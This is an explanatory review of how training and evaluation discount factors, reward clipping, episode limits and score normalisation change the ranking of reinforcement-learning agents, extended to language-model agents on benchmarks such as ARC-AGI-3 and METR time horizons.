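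Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a low γ also helps agents that have no model and estimate the value V of each state with the Bellman recursion. Amit and colleagues prove that lowering γ from the evaluation discount γₑ has exactly the same effect as keeping γₑ and adding a penalty of

(γₑ − γ)/(2γ) × V²

if the engineer also multiplies the rewards by γₑ/γ and the learning rate by γ/γₑ. For γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the penalty is 0.05V². It pulls large value estimates towards zero, and with little data many of those estimates are large only by chance. A state that the agent rarely visits gets little of this penalty, so a low γ helps less when the data cover the environment unevenly.

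Amit and colleagues checked this on 1,000 random 4 × 4 grids and on simulated robots. They trained the robots on at most 200,000 steps and scored each final policy on its undiscounted return over 1,000 new episodes, repeating the training 20 times. A γ of around 0.99 was best with 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did better with fewer steps, although the results differed a lot between robots.

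Amit and colleagues also tried an ordinary penalty on the size of the learned parameters while keeping γ high. On the grids this worked about as well as a low γ, and on the robots it was sometimes better and sometimes worse. An engineer can therefore try to stabilize learning without making the agent short-sighted, and the penalty is worth trying first if the evaluation tests long-term planning.

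Current agents that plan with a neural-network model of their environment still do better when they look only a limited number of steps ahead. *HaM-World* (2026) reports an experiment that varied only how far ahead the planner looked, without retraining the model. The best setting was between 6 and 14 steps on each of the four tasks. At 20 steps, the return on three of the tasks was 9% to 86% lower than at the standard 6 steps, and planning took three to five times as long.

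However, a more accurate model doesn't always allow a longer horizon. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of one model on a navigation task. The version with the best one-step predictions was the worst at reaching distant goals, though with only three versions, this could also be due to differences in how much history each one used. Across the three versions, changing only how far ahead the goal lay moved the success rate between 12% and 54% under one planning budget and between 14% and 80% under another, so a success rate on this task means little unless the horizon is reported with it.

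### What a low training discount costs

A low training discount makes an agent give up long plans, and it can also make the agent stop gathering information. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that values information with a planner that considers only reward. In two of the tasks, a bandit problem and a diagnosis problem, the agents need several observations before they can decide well. At γ = 0.9 the two agents behaved identically, making about two observations in the bandit problem and six in the diagnosis problem, so a test at that discount alone would have found no difference between them. At γ = 0.99 the information-seeking agent's success rate was higher than the planner's by 22 percentage points on the bandit problem and 7 points on the diagnosis problem.

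Low discount factors can also make a task harder to learn, even if the best policy stays the same. Van Seijen and colleagues showed this with a chain of 50 positions in which moving left is always the best action. An agent that kept a separate value for each position learned the task at every γ. But when neighbouring positions shared parts of their estimates, as they do in a neural network, performance dropped sharply once γ fell below some threshold, and more sharing raised that threshold.

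Van Seijen and colleagues concluded that a low γ causes trouble because the difference in value between the best and second-best action varies so much from state to state. The usual explanation is that these differences are too small to learn, but multiplying all the rewards by 100, which makes the differences 100 times larger, changed little. On a simple chain with a single reward, the difference 40 steps from the reward is 68% of the difference right next to it at γ = 0.99, but only 1.6% at γ = 0.9. A network that shares its estimates across states has to be accurate for both the large and the small differences at once.

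To fix this, they learned the values on a logarithmic scale, which makes the differences more even. On a tuning set of six Atari games, with γ between 0.84 and 0.99, the standard DQN agent did best at 0.99 and the logarithmic version at 0.96. Much lower settings of γ still did worse. The best training discount therefore depends partly on the algorithm, and using the same training γ for every agent may handicap some of them.

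### Varying the discount and the reward scale together

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) provides an unusually clear test because the best possible score is roughly known. The agent controls a search algorithm that must find a hidden string of n bits and receives the number of correct bits after each guess. At each step, the agent chooses how many candidates the algorithm tries. Its reward is the gain in correct bits minus the number of guesses used, and the score is the average number of guesses needed to find the string, with no discount.

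They trained DDQN and PPO agents for 500,000 steps. DDQN is a version of DQN that uses a second copy of its network to avoid overestimating values. They tried plain rewards, rewards divided by n, and rewards shifted down by a constant. The shift encourages exploration because the agent's estimates start near zero. When every actual reward is below that, the actions the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't.

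The table gives the number of guesses per bit for n = 200, where lower is better. A policy derived from theory needs 6.24 and a near-optimal one 5.61.

| Training γ | DDQN, plain rewards | DDQN, rewards divided by n | DDQN, shifted rewards | PPO, rewards divided by n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.72 | 7.49 | 7.12 | 7.55 |
| 0.99 | 7.05 | 6.82 | 5.72 | 7.41 |
| 0.995 | 6.72 | 6.32 | 5.81 | 7.17 |
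| 0.9998 | 5.88 | 5.76 | 5.90 | 7.11 |
| 1 | 5.86 | 5.71 | 5.90 | 6.86 |

With plain or divided rewards, DDQN beat the theoretical policy only when γ was 1 or almost 1. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to episode length. Even for n = 100, the theoretical policy takes about 150 steps, longer than the 100-step horizon at γ = 0.99.

With shifted rewards, the best γ was 0.99. A constant shift of b per step changes the value of an endless run by b/(1−γ). For b = −3, this is −300 at γ = 0.99 and −15,000 at γ = 0.9998. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that such large changes destabilise learning, though their measurements only partly support this. An engineer who switched reward schemes would therefore have to tune γ again.

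PPO never reached the theoretical policy at this size. It learns directly from the returns of whole runs, which vary much more without a discount. An automated search over PPO's settings, including γ, made learning steadier but didn't produce better policies on the larger problems.

These results are compatible with those of Amit and colleagues. A low γ helps when data are scarce relative to the difficulty of the task, and hurts when episodes are much longer than the horizon and there is enough data to learn them.

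The table gives the score of the best policy from each set of training runs, so it doesn't show that some agents learned much more reliably than others. DDQN scored almost the same with undiscounted, divided rewards (5.71) as with shifted rewards at γ = 0.99 (5.72). But averaged over all of training, the first setup was 3.60 guesses per bit worse than the theoretical policy, and the second was only 1.43 worse. In another case (n = 100, divided rewards, γ = 0.99), 29% of the policies that Nguyen and colleagues checked during training performed about as well as the theoretical one, but only 9% did in the last quarter of training, so a user who kept the final policy would probably have got a bad one.

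### How clipping reverses a ranking

Dividing rewards by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, but clipping them can change it. Atari games award points on very different scales, and clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 let the original DQN agent use the same learning rate for every game. The three popular software libraries that Castro examined all clip rewards by default. The reported score normally uses the game's own points, so clipping adds a second difference between what the agent optimises and how it is scored.

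Suppose an agent in a game can either collect a coin worth 10 points every 5 steps or repeatedly complete a 100-step maze that ends with a treasure worth 1,000 points.

| | Coins | Treasure |
|---|---|---|
| Points in 1,000 steps | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Discounted value at γ = 0.99 | 196 | 583 |
| Clipped reward in 1,000 steps | 200 | 10 |
| Discounted value of clipped rewards at γ = 0.99 | 19.6 | 0.58 |

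The treasure is better with or without discounting, but clipping the rewards makes the coins look at least 20 times better than the treasure. Raising γ can't correct this, because even at γ = 1 the clipped return only counts how many rewards the agent gets. If the agent collects coins, an evaluator who knows only the training discount might blame a short horizon. Retraining the agent with the rewards divided by 1,000 would show whether clipping was the cause.

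Clipping treats penalties the same way. An exploring agent that loses 1,000 points gets the same signal as one that loses a single point, so clipping can also lead an agent to take large risks.

### Time limits and human-normalised scores

In the 2015 work that introduced DQN for Atari, each evaluation game ended after five minutes. Thirty minutes has since become a common limit. Suppose one agent earns a steady 100 points a minute, while another spends its first ten minutes reaching a later level without scoring and then earns 200 a minute. The first agent leads 500 to 0 after five minutes, but the second leads 4,000 to 3,000 after thirty. In 2019, Toromanoff and colleagues proposed removing the limit.

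Some software also ends a training episode whenever the player loses a life. Castro notes that this is the default in two popular libraries but not in two others, and that it can change the results a lot. If the algorithm treats a lost life as a true ending, the agent gets no credit for anything it earns with its remaining lives, so it has no reason to risk a life to explore.

To combine games, researchers usually convert each score to a human-normalised score:

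(agent's score − random agent's score) / (human's score − random agent's score)

The human score comes from a single tester in the 2015 DQN work, so 100% is that person's level, not the limit of human skill. Some evaluations cap each game at 100%. In the example above, if the human scores 3,000 and a random agent scores 0, the two agents being compared both get 100% after thirty minutes, and the late scorer's extra 1,000 points don't count.

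However, the cap keeps a high score on one easy game from hiding a failure to explore in another. Suppose agent P scores 1,000% on an easy game and 0% on one that requires exploration, while agent Q scores 120% and 80%. Without a cap, P averages 500% and Q averages 100%. With scores capped at 100%, P averages 50% and Q averages 90%. The cap also hides any gains above the human level within a game. Reporting the raw score for every game avoids having to choose between capped and uncapped results. Castro also recommends this, having found that the ranking of DQN and a later agent, Rainbow, can change dramatically with the choice of games.

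### An agent with many discount factors

If the best training discount differs between games, an agent can try several. DeepMind's Agent57, published in 2020, trained 32 policies with different discount factors and bonuses for reaching unfamiliar situations. A bandit algorithm chose which policy to run in each episode, favouring those that had recently earned the most undiscounted points. The agent could therefore use a short horizon and plenty of exploration at first, and a longer horizon later.

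Agent57 was the first agent to score above the human tester on all 57 games of the standard set. These include Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where most earlier agents had found almost no reward, and Skiing, where the agent learns how well it has done only at the end of the run. Agent57 differed from earlier agents in several ways, so its success doesn't show how much the choice of discounts contributed.

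Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames of experience. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski et al., 2022) describes a successor that passed the human level on all 57 games with about 390 million frames. The final scores alone would not show most of this improvement.

Experiment length matters for the same reason. The usual Atari experiment lasts 200 million frames, or more than 38 days of continuous play, while a popular test of fast learning allows only 400,000 frames, or just under two hours, which is fewer than four full half-hour episodes. An agent has little chance in that time to learn a plan that takes ten minutes to produce a reward. Castro cites evidence that the ranking of algorithms depends heavily on experiment length, and asks researchers to explain how the length they choose fits their question.

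### What to report

A reader needs the following details to tell whether a score favours quick gains.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Training discount | Every γ used in training, how the researchers chose it, and how much time one step represents |
| Evaluation discount | One γ for all the agents compared, even if it is 1 |
| Episode length | The limit in training and in evaluation, and what else ends an episode |
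| Experiment length | The total number of training steps, and whether the agents were still improving |
| Caps and clipping | The range or level, and whether it applies to training, to the score or to both |
| Learning time | Whether the score covers all of training, its last part, new episodes afterwards or the best policy found |
| Results by environment | A learning curve for each environment, with the number of runs and their spread |

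The item on learning time needs particular care because conventions vary, and the same agent could get quite different scores under each. Van Seijen and colleagues average performance over the last 10% of training, Amit and colleagues run new episodes with the final policy, and Nguyen and colleagues pick the best of many saved policies.

The evaluator should also save the reward at every step, so it can recompute the ranking at other evaluation discounts without running anything again. The next table shows the recomputed scores for the steady agent and the late scorer over thirty minutes, or 27,000 steps. Each entry is a weighted average of points per minute, with weights that sum to 1 over the episode.

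| Evaluation γ | Effective horizon in playing time | Steady agent | Late scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1 minute | 100 | 0.02 |
| 0.9999 | 11 minutes | 100 | 73 |
| 0.99999 | 111 minutes | 100 | 127 |
| 1 | unlimited | 100 | 133 |

The ranking changes at a γ of about 0.99995, or a horizon of roughly 21 minutes. Someone who knows the job can judge whether rewards that far ahead should count. If the same agent leads at every plausible γ, the choice of discount doesn't affect the conclusion.

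Recomputing the scores doesn't show how an agent would have behaved if it had trained for a different γ. If the late scorer loses at 0.999, its algorithm might still have produced a good quick scorer if trained for that γ. To compare the algorithms rather than just these policies, the evaluator has to retrain the agents for the new γ, with the same amount of tuning for each.

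## Scoring language-model agents on long tasks

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it act, for instance by running commands or clicking on a screen, and shows it the results. A task may take dozens or hundreds of actions, often with no reward until the end. *Learning to Explore* (Hua, Yue and Ren, 2026) describes the usual reward for such agents as a single success signal, 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't.

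Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, runs the agent several times on the same task and scores each run by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If 4 runs out of 16 succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so GRPO reinforces the actions in the successful runs with a weight of 1.73 and discourages those in the failed runs with a weight of −0.58. Without a discount, every action in a successful run gets the same credit, so reading a manual at step 3 counts as much as giving the right answer at step 30. A discount would give the earlier action less credit.

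### Limits that act like a discount

Many designers leave out the discount but limit the agent in some other way. Suppose an agent can try a task immediately, which takes 10 actions and succeeds half the time. It can instead explore for 20 actions first, which raises its chance of success to 80%.

| Rule | Straight away | Explore first |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| γ = 0.99 per action | 0.45 | 0.59 |
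| γ = 0.95 per action | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Penalty of 0.005 per action | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Penalty of 0.02 per action | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Limit of 25 actions | 0.50 | 0 |

Exploring increases the agent's score if γ is above 0.977 or the penalty is below 0.015 per action, by the same break-even reasoning as for agents A and B. Under a hard limit, the agent receives either the full reward from exploring or none of it.

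A penalty also differs from a discount when the agent is likely to fail. If a task takes 30 actions and the agent succeeds 20% of the time, a penalty of 0.01 per action makes its expected score 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so it would score higher by giving up at once. A discount alone never makes giving up the better choice, because a discounted success is always worth more than zero.

The effect of γ also depends on whether it applies to each token or each action. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a single action may take 500 of them. At that length, a γ of 0.999 per token comes to only 0.61 per action, and a reward 20 actions away keeps less than 0.005% of its value.

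Training can also introduce an unintended length bias. The standard GRPO objective divides each run's contribution by its number of tokens, so a token in a successful run of 4,000 tokens gets a quarter of the reinforcement it would get in a successful run of 1,000. This favours short successes over long ones. Each token in a long failed run is also penalised less than one in a short failed run, so the effect isn't a simple length penalty.

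In the *ProCredit* experiments, models trained with an explicit discount took fewer turns and became less accurate. But removing every limit leaves the agent with no incentive to stop exploring.

### Rewarding useful exploration

Hua and colleagues wanted agents to explore only when they were uncertain. They tested 12 combinations of three model sizes and four existing training methods on AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in phone apps. Simply telling the agents to explore lowered the success rate in 8 of them.

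Their own method, exploration-aware policy optimisation (EAPO), has the agent write three things at each step: what it wants to find out, a summary of what it has learned so far, and its next action. A second model estimates how useful the agent's current notes are for completing the task, which Hua and colleagues express as a probability, q. It also estimates how useful the notes would be with the newly observed screen or page added, q′. The exploration reward is

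max(q, γ²q′)

The factor is γ² because exploring takes at least two steps, one to see something new and one to use it. New information raises the reward only if q′ is more than 1/γ² times as large as q. The notes must become more than four times as useful at γ = 0.5, and more than about 1.23 times as useful at γ = 0.9. At γ = 1, any improvement is enough.

This γ therefore weights an exploration reward, which EAPO adds to the reward for completing the task. The value γ = 0.9 in the paper's list of settings doesn't imply the usual effective horizon of 10 steps.

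Before reinforcement learning, EAPO also has the agent practise undoing its actions, for example by pressing a "back" button, so that it can look at a page and return. During reinforcement learning, EAPO compares an action only with others taken in the same state after the same number of earlier visits. Otherwise it would compare an exploratory action on a first visit with the well-informed action on a later one, and the exploratory action would nearly always seem worse.

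Hua and colleagues tested EAPO in four environments. ALFWorld has household tasks described in text, WebShop has online shopping tasks, AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 phone apps, and OSWorld has 369 tasks in desktop and web applications. They trained Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. With the largest model, EAPO's success rate was 76% on ALFWorld (compared with 61% for the best existing training method), 66% on WebShop (48%), 82% on AndroidWorld (62%) and 64% on OSWorld (56%). An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on AndroidWorld still achieved 61% on OSWorld.

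They then varied γ from 0.5 to 1.0. The table shows the average number of steps the agents took and the improvement in the notes that each γ requires.

| γ | Improvement needed, 1/γ² | ALFWorld | WebShop | AndroidWorld | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 13.2 | 11.8 |
| 0.6 | 2.78 | 14.8 | 12.7 | 16.5 | 15.1 |
| 0.7 | 2.04 | 17.3 | 15.4 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.56 | 19.6 | 17.9 | 21.6 | 20.1 |
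| 0.9 | 1.23 | 22.5 | 19.8 | 22.7 | 21.3 |
| 0.95 | 1.11 | 31.8 | 27.6 | 30.9 | 29.4 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 43.9 | 38.7 | 44.8 | 42.6 |

The number of steps rises with γ in every environment and roughly doubles between 0.9 and 1.0. Hua and colleagues report that at low values of γ, the incentive to explore becomes so weak that training amounts to ordinary GRPO. At very high values, the agents gathered redundant information that interfered with their decisions. The researchers chose 0.9 for all four environments.

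The direction of this effect is clear, but the step counts need some caution. In a separate comparison of training methods, EAPO took 58.5 steps on ALFWorld and 33.2 on WebShop, far more than in the sweep at γ = 0.9, although the figures for the other two environments agree. It also took 14.6 more steps than GRPO on ALFWorld, which doesn't fit the claim that EAPO adds at most 10.

Removing the exploration reward lowered the largest model's success rate on ALFWorld from 76% to 48%. But the success rate doesn't account for the number of steps, so it can't show whether the extra exploration was worth the steps it took.

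### How ARC-AGI-3 counts exploration

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games in which the agent has to explore, even though exploring lowers its score. At each turn it sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and chooses an action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the agent learned earlier. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, or about seven per game.

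The score in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts every action in the game, whether the agent is testing a rule or carrying out a plan, but not the reasoning between actions. Ten members of the public tried each game. The human baseline for a level, h, is the number of actions taken by the upper-median player among those who completed it, for example the third best out of five. The players were also seeing the game for the first time, so the baseline includes their exploration. An agent loses points only for using more than h actions.

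If the agent completes a level in a actions, its score for that level is

min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Twice as many actions as the baseline give 25%, and ten times as many give 1%. The score has a ceiling of 115%, which an agent reaches with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. (The formula printed in the paper puts the square outside the cap, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scorer, gives the formula as above.)

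The game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. A second ceiling limits the game's score to the weighted share of levels completed, so no game can score above 100%. The table applies these rules to a game with five levels and a baseline of 20 actions per level.

| Agent | Actions on each level | Total actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the baseline | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100 | 100% |
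| Explores thoroughly at first, then matches the baseline | 60, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 140 | 94% |
| Explores thoroughly at first, then does slightly better | 60, 18, 18, 18, 18 | 132 | 100% |
| Explores a little on every level | 28, 28, 28, 28, 28 | 140 | 51% |
| Guesses level 1, then works slowly | 10, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 170 | 31% |
| Guesses levels 1 and 2, never completes level 3 | 10, 10 | – | 20% |

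In the second row, the 40 extra actions reduce the level 1 score to 11%, but level 1 counts for only a fifteenth of the total score. An agent that spreads the same 40 extra actions over all the levels loses almost half its score. The rules therefore reward agents that explore early and use what they learn in later levels. Exploration needed only on the last level lowers the score much more. An agent that matches the baseline on the first four levels and takes 60 actions on the fifth scores 70%.

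The ceiling also keeps agents from gaining by guessing. An agent that always takes 20 actions averages 100% on a level. One that guesses, taking 10 or 30 actions with equal probability, averages 80%, but would average 222% without the ceiling. In an earlier example, a cap on each run instead put the exploring agent at a disadvantage.

Agents can rarely solve a level by guessing. The designers aimed for levels that a player choosing actions at random would solve at most once in 10,000 tries, though tutorial levels can be easier. A random player solves the first level of one public game once in 355 tries.

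The test also stops an agent that exceeds five times the human baseline on a level. The foundation calls the effect on the score negligible because an agent that completed the level at that point would get only 4% for it. This is right for that level, but an agent stopped on level 1 can't attempt the later ones. In the five-level game, an agent that would need 120 actions for level 1 and 20 for each later level would score 94% without the limit and zero with it. The limit saves money on hopeless runs, but it can also stop the slow, thorough explorers that the level weights favour.

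### The latest scores and the change of harness

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model on the semi-private games, which developers can't see beforehand, at 0.50%. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on those games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference between the two came mainly from the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model.

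In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, GPT-6 Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI-designed features to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories. The table shows selected results and the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
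|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW also corrected its own earlier comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two scores came from different harnesses.

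OpenAI had found a similar effect in July on the easier public games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the two settings enabled, while the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. Its low score came partly from lost memory, which the diagnostic tests in an earlier section separate from poor exploration.

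According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use a standardised setup without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. Both positions are reasonable because the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows what a customer might get with the developer's own tools. ARC Prize now publishes both. Anyone who reports such a score should list the harness with the other training and evaluation settings.

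A harness handmade for particular games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0% with and without it. The foundation takes this as evidence that the harness contained its designers' knowledge of certain games and didn't improve the model's general ability to explore.

### Whether wasted actions should count

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues for counting actions because they are a proxy for things that matter outside a game, including time, computing power and exposure to danger. Each unnecessary action may cost money or do damage. A score based only on success would also give full marks to an agent that tried every possibility until one worked.

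The other argument is that learning from few actions is itself an ability. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency and aims to compare people and machines on it formally. The human baseline makes this comparison possible because a person and a program can take the same actions, even though brains and computers work differently.

With maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A completion score wouldn't show this difference, and the official score doesn't show its full size, because an agent that uses half as many actions as the baseline gets the same 115% as one that uses 7% fewer. *VISTA* also reports total actions to distinguish runs with equal scores.

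ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to explore far more than people do to solve the games. For such models, much of the difference in score probably comes from whether they work out the game at all, which a completion score would also show.

The number of actions an agent takes is a poor guide to its cost if its reasoning is expensive. Astra's best run cost about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Every action also counts equally, so deleting a file would count the same as opening one.

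Whether the squared formula suits a job depends on how much each action costs. If solving a task is worth $100 and each action costs 10 cents, an agent that takes 40 actions instead of 20 leaves its user with $96 instead of $98, but its score falls to a quarter of what it was. If each action costs $2, the user gets $20 instead of $60, and the steep penalty is about right. An evaluator who cares about the user's profit should subtract the actual cost of the actions. The squared score makes more sense as a measure of how fast an agent learns.

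OpenAI notes that the models aren't told how ARC-AGI-3 scores them. The official prompt gives them only the goal of winning. A model that explores more than necessary may therefore be pursuing that goal sensibly, and its score doesn't show how it would behave if it were told that extra actions lower the score.

### Time horizons and pass marks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long skilled people need for each of a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human working time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. The agent itself may take much less time to complete a task of that length.

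The time horizon gives an agent full credit for a late success and no penalty for exploring within the limits of the run, so it is a useful check on measures that favour quick gains. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which hardly affects the trend towards agents completing much longer tasks.

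A 50% success rate is far from reliable. If an agent's risk of failure were the same for every hour of human work in a task, its chance of success would shrink with the task's length just as a reward's weight shrinks with delay under geometric discounting. An agent with a 12-hour horizon, meaning that it succeeds on half of 12-hour tasks, would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 3.9 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 10 minutes.

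The pass mark is also a poor measure of planning. One 12-hour task might consist of 24 separate half-hour repairs. An agent that completes each with a probability of 97% has about an even chance of finishing them all, without ever looking more than half an hour ahead. Another task, also counted as 12 hours, might depend on a design decision in the first hour whose consequences appear only in the last. A pass also doesn't distinguish an agent that investigated the problem and made a plan from one that tried things until the tests succeeded. To tell the difference, evaluators have to examine the record of the run or build pairs of tasks that take humans the same time, where only one requires an early sacrifice.

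The measure becomes unreliable when agents can do nearly all the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. With few failures on the longest tasks, the data hardly determine where the curve falls to 50%, so a difference between estimates of 20 and 40 hours would be weak evidence that one agent is better at long tasks. Evaluators can add longer tasks, which are expensive because people have to complete them too, or use a stricter pass mark, such as 80%. If the risk of failure were constant, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours, well within the range of the existing tasks.
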